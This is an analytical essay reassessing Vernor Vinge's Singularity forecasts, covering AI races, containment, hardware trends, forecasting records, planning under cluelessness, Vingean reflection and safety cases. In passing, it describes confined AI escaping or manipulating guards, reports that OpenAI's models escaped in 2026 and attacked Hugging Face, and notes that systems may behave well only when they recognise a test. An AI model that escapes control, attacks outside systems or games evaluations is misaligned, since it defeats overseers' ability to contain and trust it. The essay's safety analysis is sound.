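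These cases refute the general claim that people will build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because each improvement in AI brings quick rewards. Grace replies that if people understood that a superhuman machine would probably kill its makers, they would have no more reason to build one than to eat sand, which they avoid without a treaty.

But everyone able to build the machine would have to understand this. If ten companies could build one, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it was safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Their judgements would not be fully independent, since they read the same research and worry about the same accidents. Even so, the most optimistic company could easily end up making the decision.

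A ban that eventually fails may still last a long time. If the chance of a breach were 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a hundred. Vinge could then be right that the Singularity will come if it can, but wrong that nobody could delay it beyond thirty years. Grace complains that people who worry about AI often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

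Believing that a race is unavoidable can also help cause one. In the game with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, a player who is sure that the other will build does better to build too. Vinge raised a similar concern in 1998, when Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge found the argument appealing but warned that many successful ideologies had combined these two claims, whether or not they were true, though he added that sometimes both are.

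### Whether people could contain a superhuman machine

Vinge also argued that people could not safely contain a superhuman machine. Drexler had proposed physical barriers or built-in rules, but Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

His argument against physical barriers, the story of the fast-thinking prisoner, needs only weak superhumanity. At the millionfold speed he imagined, one day outside gives the machine a million days of thought:

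1,000,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 2,700 years.

While its guards take an hour for lunch, it has about 114 years to consider what to say when they come back.

Drexler's side can answer that the machine would have a lot of time but very little information. If the guards sent it 1,000 bits a second, it would receive about one bit every 17 minutes of its own time. If they answered one question a day, it would wait 2,700 years for each answer, so it could hardly learn to manipulate them by trial and error. The guards could also accept only results they can check without trusting the machine, such as formal proofs.

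People would want more than proofs from a confined machine. If a company asked for a new drug or a plan to defeat its competitors, it would have to act on the answer before it fully understood the consequences. Confinement therefore becomes less safe as the machine becomes more useful. The escape of OpenAI's models in 2026 showed that a machine can get out without anything close to a millionfold advantage in speed.

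Vinge thought built-in rules had a similar drawback, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machine. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the same trade-off in their model, which subtracted safety from capability, yet the two competing teams still took full precautions when neither knew its own capability or the other's. Safe machines lose only if the rules reduce capability by a lot compared with the other differences between competitors.

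Buyers may also prefer the rules. Few companies would hire an accountant who worked twice as fast but might empty their bank accounts. This caution protects everyone as long as the buyer would suffer most of the harm and can see the danger beforehand. It protects much less against a machine that would make its owner rich while endangering everyone else.

Even a company that confines its own machine perfectly can't stop a rival from releasing a similar one, so Drexler's approach would need much the same agreement between competitors as a ban would.

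## The forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030, reassessed

Even if competition makes superhuman intelligence unavoidable, it might take a century to arrive. In his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that the means to create it would exist within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

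The first deadline passed at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Whether people had the means by then depends on what counts as "means". Vinge was arguably right if somebody builds a superhuman mind by 2030 using more of the kinds of chips and neural networks that existed in 2023, but he was wrong if it takes a discovery that nobody had made by the first deadline. The second deadline is easier to apply and is about four years away.

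Some people dismissed the forecast before the period it covered began. The novelist Bruce Sterling said in a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2004) that it was almost 2005 and the world was "still intelligible". He added that the Singularity felt like an idea from the dot-com bubble, with no business model. His first point was weak, because 2005 was the earliest date Vinge thought likely. His second is much less convincing now that AI companies buy so many chips that other users struggle to get them.

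### How far the hardware has come

Vinge relied on the growth of computing power, but people disagreed about how much a mind would need. In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reported three opinions among the participants:

- A minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, or at most a thousand times too weak.
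- The majority agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, which means between 2002 and 2032.
- Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, so that computers might be ten orders of magnitude short, or ten billion times too weak.

The TOP500 project has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a large set of equations. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, the first leader was a CM-5, built by Thinking Machines itself. It can stand in for the largest computers of 1992. The later figures come from TOP500 (2002) and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026):

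| Fastest supercomputer | Operations a second | Gain since June 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| CM-5, June 1993 | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | – |
| Earth Simulator, November 2002 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 600 times (2.8 orders) |
| LineShine, November 2026 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 million times (7.6 orders) |

If the brain was 1,000 times as fast as the CM-5, a supercomputer matched it in 2004, when IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 60 trillion operations a second. If the brain was 10 billion times as fast, LineShine is still about 270 times too slow. The speed of the fastest supercomputer has doubled about every 18 months since 2002, and at that rate closing the gap would take another twelve years.

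The camps disagreed about brains rather than computers, so these gains can't show which camp was right. The estimates that Restrepo cites, of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, make the brain five to seven orders of magnitude faster than the CM-5. The fastest supercomputer passed the lower figure in 2011 and the higher one in 2022. Both dates fall within the majority's range, so on current estimates the majority was right. Computers have also learned to write essays and beat Go champions on hardware far weaker than the third camp's estimate of the brain. This doesn't refute that camp, since a machine might do these things with less computation than a brain uses, but it makes the camp's estimate less important.

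The largest AI data centres have more computing power than any supercomputer. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the two biggest together match about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each site averages about 10²¹, ten orders of magnitude more than the CM-5. This comparison favours the data centres because it uses their theoretical top speed and much less precise arithmetic than TOP500 requires. Even so, the gap that the most pessimistic camp suspected in 1992 may be nearly closed.

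Hardware has therefore kept to Vinge's schedule fairly well, and whether the rest of his forecast comes true depends mainly on software.

### The symptoms to watch for

Vinge named several signs that would show the Singularity was approaching. The first was that automation would replace "higher and higher level jobs", leaving the truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite and finally causing true technological unemployment. Programs now draft contracts, translate novels and write software, all of which needed trained people in 1993. But mass unemployment has not followed. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who had a job was about 79 per cent in 1993 and slightly above 80 per cent in 2025. Either people have moved to other work as quickly as machines took over their tasks, or the machines still need a lot of human help.

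Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea seemed to need decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Google researchers described the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in a June 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year. Most of the public first met the technology in ChatGPT, more than five years after the paper. That is much faster than decades but slower than eighteen months. The internet would have sped up the spread of ideas whether or not superhuman minds were coming, so faster spread is weak evidence that they are.

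Vinge also predicted that the idea of the Singularity would become commonplace. It is now so common that the head of OpenAI can say on a podcast that we are in it.

The most useful sign Vinge listed was the one that would count against his forecast: hardware levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate their design work. Supercomputer progress did slow. The speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 12 months between 1993 and 2002, and if that had continued, the fastest machine would now be about 200 times faster than LineShine, today's fastest.

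Growth looks even more like a plateau in the newest list. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that only 27 machines were new, the fewest since the list began, and that the total speed of all 500 rose 4.4 per cent in six months. At that rate, the total would take about eight years to double. The list also misses some large machines, because China's national laboratories and an important American centre do not submit results (The Next Platform, 2025).

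But the cause is almost the reverse of the one Vinge described. ITPro reports TOP500's explanation that AI companies have bought up the memory and other parts that supercomputers need, and that technical progress has not slowed. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5 times a year, doubling about every nine months. Engineers are also automating more of their design work. In November 2026, TOP500's news page carried a report that Nvidia and the design-software company Cadence had released AI models for this purpose.

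### The chance that software would fail

In 1998, Vinge ranked the ways things might turn out, while calling it "really foolish" to bet. Finney and colleagues preserve his list, from most to least likely:

1. A very hard takeoff, produced by networks of many small cooperating programs.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with the gentle "Metaman" merger of people and machines.

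He therefore thought the two most likely outcomes were the most sudden kind of Singularity and no Singularity at all. He seems to have been quite unsure what would happen, though fairly sure that it depended on software.

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of programmers not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", although his own 1993 date had rested on one. He preferred to work out several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He reasoned that an exponential curve can collapse, flatten or keep rising. It might collapse if something like an electromagnetic pulse destroyed semiconductors everywhere at once. If it flattened, the result would be "legacy software forever", with programmers choosing between searching through old code and rewriting what already existed. If it kept rising for long enough, the result would be our successors. A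 fourth scenario, in which computers let governments enforce the law everywhere, was not tied to any particular curve.

As a sign of the flat curve, he proposed a counterpart to Moore's law, in which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If a program gains one unit of usefulness when its hardware improves from 10 to 100, the next unit requires an improvement from 100 to 1,000. Modern AI follows something like this rule. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published graphs showing that test scores rose by roughly equal steps each time computing power grew by the same factor. Progress can still be steady under this rule as long as hardware power grows exponentially. It levels off only if buyers decide that the next unit is not worth ten times the price, and so far they have kept paying.

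The same talk contains one of Vinge's best predictions. He thought that near the Singularity, the largest projects would go beyond software engineering altogether. Customers would be sure they could recognise what they wanted but unable to specify it exactly. Programming would resemble evolution, embryology or teaching, and neural networks might finally have enough hardware to work as hoped. The results would waste so much computing power that the programmers of 2005 would look frugal, and the waste would be hard to locate. He asked whether people should trust such software with their lives. His prediction fairly describes how companies now train language models. His second scenario has not come about, perhaps because developers got past the limits of software engineering by training programs that they could not have written.

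He still took failure seriously enough to give a whole talk on it. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams":

1. Software projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail in more and more spectacular ways.
2. Customers stop wanting advanced hardware, since nobody can use it properly.
3. Manufacturers slow their improvements, although no physical barrier prevents them from continuing.
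4. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly because it lacks new computers.
5. People are left with superb entertainment and enormous databases that no software can properly exploit.

Vernor Vinge joked that by 2040 elderly nerds would wander around their old-folks homes asking where the Singularity was. The Long Now Foundation (2007) summarised the main cause of its failure to arrive as software that keeps failing to match improvements in hardware.

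The first step has happened often. Britain, for example, abandoned a national system for health records in 2011 after spending billions of pounds. But the opposite of the second step has happened. Demand for advanced chips now exceeds supply, and the enormous databases turned out to be what language models needed for training.

Vinge then described three futures without superhuman minds. In one, nuclear powers again threaten each other with mutual destruction and eventually carry it out. In another, a smaller population enjoys a long golden age. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the golden age, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thought settlements beyond the Earth were the best hope of surviving such disasters. But he told the audience that he still expected the Singularity unless a catastrophe came first.

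### What AI can do, and what "superhuman" means

Machines already outperform humans at games such as chess and Go, but winning games doesn't show how well a machine handles a long piece of work. To measure this, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then used those times to find the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, it reported that this "time horizon" was about one hour for the best model it had tested. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. Twenty-one months of growth at these rates would bring it to between 8 and 38 hours, or one to five working days, by November 2026.

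A time horizon of a week would not make a machine a reliable employee. The same model that completed one-hour tasks half the time could do only 15-minute tasks if it had to succeed four times out of five. METR's tasks also had clear goals and a way to score the result, which many of the hardest jobs lack.

AI research matters most to Vinge's forecast, because he expected superhuman minds to speed up progress by designing better ones. Machines could do much of this work without speeding it up greatly. Suppose a project spends 40 per cent of its time on programming, 30 per cent waiting for experiments and 30 per cent deciding what to try next. If AI made the programming instant, the project would still take 60 per cent as long, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast. A company could then truthfully report that AI wrote all its code even though its research pace had not doubled. No AI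 developer has yet shown a sustained doubling of its research pace.

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for such evidence. In a 2025 experiment, METR let experienced programmers use AI on some of their tasks, chosen at random, and not on others. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they used it. The tools have improved since, so this result is weak evidence about programmers now, but it is a good reason to distrust estimates that nobody has checked against measured times.

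AI systems still have other weaknesses. A language model usually stops learning when its training ends, except through any notes it can keep, whereas a new employee continues to improve on the job. Superhuman Go programs can lose to a trick that a beginner could spot. A model may also pursue a task in ways its owner would never have allowed, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face.

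Whether all this amounts to superhuman intelligence depends on the definition, and Vinge used several. In 1993, he wrote of "greater than human intelligence". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he predicted creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, assuming computing kept improving exponentially for another few decades. By 2007, his definition required creatures that surpass us "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

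The 2007 version is the hardest to satisfy, because a single remaining weakness is enough to fail it. No machine meets it in late 2026. Machines would already have met a standard of knowing more facts and answering more exam questions than any person. An intermediate standard requires a machine to clearly exceed the ablest humans in general intellectual ability. Reasonable people can disagree about how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses, but that much disagreement suggests that machines do not yet clearly exceed the ablest humans.

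### Forecasts from fast to slow

Forecasters who give very different dates are often predicting different things. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is among the fastest. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of that year, though some of its authors thought a later date more likely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner across most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, but might take much longer.

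A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, which Grace led, gave much later dates. It asked about the same future in two ways:

| What machines could do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, with full automation | 2037 | 2116 |

A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks. Yet the researchers' median forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Small changes in a question's wording evidently affect forecasts more than most disagreements between optimists and sceptics do.

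The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and that it will take decades to transform the economy because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They could be right even if a superhuman machine appeared in a laboratory by 2030. Vinge's forecast of the date would then be correct, but the post-human era he expected would not follow shortly after.

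### Whether forecasts get worse as the event approaches

The claims that prediction fails are about the world after superhuman intelligence, so they don't strictly imply anything about forecasts of the years before it. But Vinge thought people would feel the effects in advance. He wrote that the Singularity would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs", and that the event that triggered it would probably surprise even the researchers responsible. If he was right and the event is close, forecasts made equally far ahead should be getting less accurate.

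Older forecasts were unreliable. Vinge quotes Good's 1965 opinion that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. In the debate reproduced by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky thought that with the backing of a Manhattan Project and computing power equal to a brain's, he could create a transhuman intelligence within five years, or ten if he had to use a good part of the 1998 internet instead. He never received that backing, so his claim remains untested. The workshop majority forecast hardware much more accurately, even though its range extended forty years ahead.

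The best recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022, it asked experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, to predict AI results up to 2025. The institute later worked out how likely they had thought the results that actually occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on competition mathematics (MATH) | 21% | 9% |
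| Score reached on exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 9% | 2% |

These are large errors for a three-year forecast, and the forecasters with the best records made the largest. But the four errors reflect one mistake, since anyone who underestimated language models would have got them all wrong. The same forecasters also erred outside AI, expecting too much progress in some climate technologies. The Olympiad result carried about 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters, much less than the 13 bits of AlphaGo's move 37.

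*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. Its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones had come true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, or about six months' progress in nine, while most of the others were on schedule. Although they graded their own work, the result is not flattering enough to raise much suspicion of bias. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the superintelligence they described for the end of 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029, still before Vinge's deadline.

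Researchers' long-range forecasts have become less stable. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 estimated an even chance of machines doing every task by 2061 and 2060, respectively. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. This is roughly what we would expect if the future were becoming harder to predict, but also if researchers had learned something important and changed their minds.

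The record does not show that errors are growing. The forecasts cover different questions and were made different lengths of time ahead, and a three-month error in a forecast made nine months ahead can't be fairly compared with an error of several years in one made three years ahead. To test Vinge's idea properly, somebody would have to ask the same kinds of question every year, always the same length of time ahead, and see whether the errors increased. The institute began a regular panel of AI experts in 2025 that could eventually provide such data. The direction of the errors would matter too. Forecasters who always predicted dates that were too late could correct themselves by choosing earlier ones, but no such correction would help if their errors grew in both directions.

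## Whether an unpredictable future defeats planning for AI safety

Uncertainty about when superhuman minds will arrive makes it harder to prepare for them, but complete ignorance of what follows would seem to make preparation pointless. Bostrom raised this objection in his 1998 comment on Vinge, arguing that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect it, and we have no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. For example, we would have no reason to think that testing an AI before releasing it makes a good outcome more likely.

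Anyone who accepts the strong opacity claim should stop working on AI safety, at least where the work is meant to benefit the world that superhuman minds will run. This implication is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Whether the claim ends inquiry

Other critics worried that the claim discouraged people from thinking about the future. Sandberg complained, in a passage that the writer Damien Broderick quoted, that many discussions ended when somebody said that we can't predict anything about the world after the singularity. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God", and added that people who see the singularity as destiny tend to feel helpless. Hanson wrote that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people who thought about the future. Some of Vinge's fans rebuked others for trying to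 analyse the world after the singularity, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge did not, although he speculated about that world himself.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity, but he also wrote that people are "the initiators" and are free to choose initial conditions that make it take a less hostile course than it otherwise might. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. Ski patrols set off avalanches with explosives when nobody is on the slopes below, even though they can't predict where any block of snow will stop.

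Vinge admitted that it may not be clear "what the right guiding nudge really is". His own candidate was intelligence amplification, but he could not show that it was safer than building separate machines.

### How little foresight a plan needs

A planner doesn't need a detailed picture of the later world. Suppose that this world will be either good, which is worth 1,000 units, or bad, which is worth nothing. A government can require careful testing of AI systems at a cost of 2 units:

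| Chance of a good world without testing | Chance with testing | Expected gain from testing, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −2 |
| 50% | 50.2% | 0 |
| 50% | 51% | +8 |
| 1% | 2% | +8 |

Testing isn't worthwhile if it improves the odds by less than a fifth of a percentage point, but the government could then look for something cheaper or more effective. Planning would be pointless only if every possible action led to the same odds. A difference of one percentage point gives the government a good reason to act, even if it has no idea what the good world would be like and even if, as in the last row, a bad one is almost certain either way. If the bad world is human extinction, reducing its probability by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive.

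The government does need to know whether testing raises or lowers the chance of a good world. If testing is equally likely to raise or lower it by one point, the expected benefit is zero, and the government has wasted 2 units.

### When the evidence favours no action

Philosophers call this situation cluelessness, and it affects ordinary actions too. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are almost entirely ignorant of the consequences of what we do. He thought this was a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that consequences make actions right or wrong.

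In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when both people meet others on their way home, and when those others meet someone else. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then among the effects of helping the old lady.

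These effects won't fade with time, and they probably won't cancel out. If each one makes the world better or worse by one unit at random, on average the total will be about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. Greaves therefore accepts that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping will turn out better than walking past.

She argues that this shouldn't stop anyone from helping. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. The two stories cancel in the expected value, which leaves the old lady's safe crossing as the reason to help. Lenman objected that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no evidence for one over another. That principle can give contradictory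 probabilities, depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

Greaves replies that only an unrestricted principle has this fault, and that anyone who trusts the results of medical trials already relies on a restricted one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, does not use any such principle. Its author has seen no compelling reason to change the estimate that saving one life saves one life.

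If the strong opacity claim were true, AI safety would resemble the old lady's case. We would have no more reason to expect testing to improve the world after superhuman intelligence than to worsen it. Those effects would cancel, and we would decide whether to test based on its earlier effects, such as preventing accidents next year. We would still have reason to do some planning, but not the kind that Bostrom wanted to defend.

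The weak opacity claim allows us to know more, but this can make decisions harder, because what we know may conflict. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have some reason to expect one action's remote effects to be much better than another's, some reason to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect population size, and there are reasonable arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

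Many AI policy choices could help in one way and do harm in another, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes several. Merging the leading AI projects into one would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands. Giving digital minds rights might give them less reason to seize power by force, but it might also rule out some ways of making them safe. Someone who wants progress to be slower at its peak may still have a reason to speed up research on algorithms now, because that would leave machines fewer improvements to make in a sudden burst.

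Greaves explores the idea that in these cases a rational person should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose reasonable estimates of how merging the projects would change the chance of a good world range from a two-percentage-point decrease to a three-point increase. On a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so we may merge the projects or leave them separate. On a restrictive rule, an action is impermissible if some alternative is better on any estimate. This rules out both options, so it can't guide someone who must choose one of them. A third rule allows that there may be no definite answer.

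Greaves also takes seriously a sceptic's reply that rational people should settle on one probability however they can and then act on the expected value. Someone who gave the two extreme estimates equal weight would expect a gain of half a point and so would merge the projects, though probably without much confidence. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than she believes.

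Complex cluelessness gives us no reason to prefer doing nothing, since the remote effects of doing nothing are just as hard to weigh. It also doesn't apply to every choice. Even the liberal rule forbids an action that is worse than some alternative on every reasonable estimate. For example, checking whether a new model can help people make biological weapons seems better than not checking on any reasonable estimate. A planner can look for actions that are better on every reasonable estimate and, where possible, postpone those on which the estimates disagree.

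### Acting before lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which institutions or values become fixed for a very long time. If lock-in is possible, some distant effects are easier to foresee, because a lasting arrangement keeps having the same sort of effect. For example, if a dictator could use machines to keep his regime in power for a thousand years, anyone who helped stop his coup would have a fairly good idea of what they had prevented. Bostrom's track hypothesis also implies that some distant effects are easier to foresee, because it holds that the first superhuman minds will keep their values and shape the distant future to fit them.

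MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people must deal with early and which they can leave to later AI systems. They expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will produce a century of technological progress within ten years. To show how this would shorten the time for decisions, they imagine the events since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

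A sceptic could say that we need to solve only one problem now, which is how to give superhuman AI the right goals. If we fail, it will take over and nothing else will matter, and if we succeed, it can solve our other problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. Chemists who search for new drugs by hand today will add little once AI can search much faster. Nanotechnology will probably also come late enough that most preparation for it can wait. But they argue that other problems can't:

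- A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. The group would then also control any superhuman AI that followed, so nobody else could ask that AI to restore the balance of power.
- Treaties take years to negotiate, and early ones can last. The most important treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse thought governments were likely to make major new agreements by about 2027.
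- Politicians and company heads usually hold their posts for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion starts may still be in charge when it ends.
- AI researchers can refuse to work for irresponsible companies, but they will lose most of this influence once machines can do their jobs.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of reaching superintelligence first. Each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so the first tenth matters much more to it than the last. If the winner takes everything, each country can expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If they agree beforehand that the loser will get 20 per cent, each can expect

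(√0.8 + √0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.67,

so both should sign. Once one of them has won, sharing would reduce the value of its prize from 1 to 0.89, and it would have no reason to sign. It would also have a reason to break an agreement it had signed earlier, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such promises credible.

Acting early can also lock in a mistake. A treaty that lasts sixty years preserves its drafters' errors for that long, and the drafters of an early AI treaty would understand the later world much less well than their successors.

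### Plans that do tolerably well in several futures

One way to limit such mistakes is to postpone irreversible decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send probes to settle other solar systems, at least temporarily or unless there is widespread approval. People could then use AI to help them think about how to govern space before anyone claimed it.

Waiting is worthwhile only if people will decide better later. Suppose the right decision is worth 100 units and the wrong one nothing, that today we could only guess between two options, and that waiting loses 5 units whichever we choose. Deciding today has an expected value of 50. If waiting would give us an 80 per cent chance of being right, its expected value is 80 − 5 = 75. Waiting is better than deciding today as long as that chance is above 55 per cent. If we learned nothing useful in the meantime, we would still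 be guessing, and the expected value would fall to 45.

When a decision can't wait, a planner can compare how each option would turn out in several possible futures. Vinge liked to think in scenarios, which he said could suggest "symptoms to watch for and safest strategies". In 1998, Mitchell Porter proposed a systematic way to produce them. A planner would collect all existing scenarios, including those without a singularity, and list the questions on which they differ. Each question would become one axis of a matrix, and an empty cell would represent a scenario nobody had developed. Ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 cells. Vinge found the method attractive for something like the Singularity, but noted that scenario work sometimes benefits from concentrating on three or four possibilities.

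The table uses the three possibilities that Vinge himself chose for planning. The scores are invented, with 10 as the best. A plan's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best plan for that scenario:

| Plan | No Singularity | Soft takeoff | Hard takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the possibility | 10 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Prepare only for a hard takeoff | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
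| Prepare cheaply and stay flexible | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The flexible plan is the best in only one scenario, but it never falls more than 3 units short of the best plan. A planner can see this without assigning probabilities to the scenarios, but probabilities may still change the decision. If the other two scenarios are equally likely, someone who puts the chance of a hard takeoff above about 54 per cent would do better on average to prepare only for that.

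People can often prepare without doing much in advance, because a promise can depend on a condition. An AI company might promise to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. Until then, it has to do little except run the tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on an event that will mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without such a marker, people may never agree that it is time to act if each step is modest.

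A table of possible futures can't include one that nobody has thought of. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that technologies we haven't yet imagined might make up most of what is coming. They therefore put a good deal of effort into measures that would help with almost any problem, such as AI tools that check arguments, and rules that let civil servants use the best models. A government that reasons well and quickly should cope better with any surprise.

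### Approving a successor that nobody can predict

An organisation that has built a superhuman machine must decide whether to switch it on. Under Vingean uncertainty, it can't decide by predicting what the machine will do. An AI that designs an improved version of itself faces the same problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2015) examine in *Vingean Reflection*. They want the AI's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

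The AI can't approve its successor's actions one at a time, because it doesn't know what they will be. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, says the AI should refer to those actions "only inside of quantifiers", such as "every" and "some". It would try to prove that every action the successor takes will be safe, without working out any particular action. Similarly, if a bank's program refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance, its programmers can prove that no series of withdrawals will take an account below zero, without knowing what withdrawals customers will attempt.

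A logical obstacle arises if the successor reasons in the same way as the original. Suppose that each acts only when it can prove, in the same formal system T, that the action is safe:

1. The original knows that before the successor does anything, it will have proved in T that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the original has to conclude that the action really will be safe.
3. It therefore needs to prove in T that whatever T proves about safety is true.
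4. But by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when T can already prove X.
5. So the original would need to be able to prove each action safe itself, although it can't foresee the actions.

Löb's theorem also shows why adding the missing principle to T would make the new system inconsistent. If the new system could prove "if this system proves X, then X" for every X, it could prove this when X is "0 = 1", and by the theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

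The original can get round this by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor does, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation would then have to use a weaker system than the last, so this is a poor method for building increasingly capable minds. Another option is to give up certainty. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that comes to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. People also trust their future reasoning without proving it sound.

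Nada Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a self-modifying system should have to supply a proof with each modification. Its designers could then prove facts about the whole system even though its program keeps changing. A fixed checker can verify each proof as it arrives, without having to foresee the modification. The logical obstacle would return if the system tried to replace the checker with another that reasoned in the same way. The method also works only for precisely stated properties. Programmers can define what it means for a program to stay within its own memory, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harming people.

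### Safety cases for systems stronger than their evaluators

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will behave safely, so developers have to rely on other evidence, which they can organise into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. Under this definition, evaluators must support the claim that the system's behaviour will stay within acceptable limits, but they don't have to predict its specific actions or be as capable as it is.

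That becomes harder as the system gets stronger. Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument that a safety case for advanced AI might use, in a 2024 paper, and each has a weakness when the system is more capable than its evaluators:

| Argument | Weakness with a stronger system |
|---|---|
| The system is unable to cause a catastrophe | A strong enough system will be able to |
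| Controls would stop it even if it tried | It may find a gap that the evaluators missed |
| It can be trusted not to try | It may behave well only because it recognises a test |
| Credible AI advisers consider it safe | Somebody has to show that the advisers are right |

Even a system that passes extensive testing can fail often once it is widely used. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests in a row, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. If people then use it a million times a day, it could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

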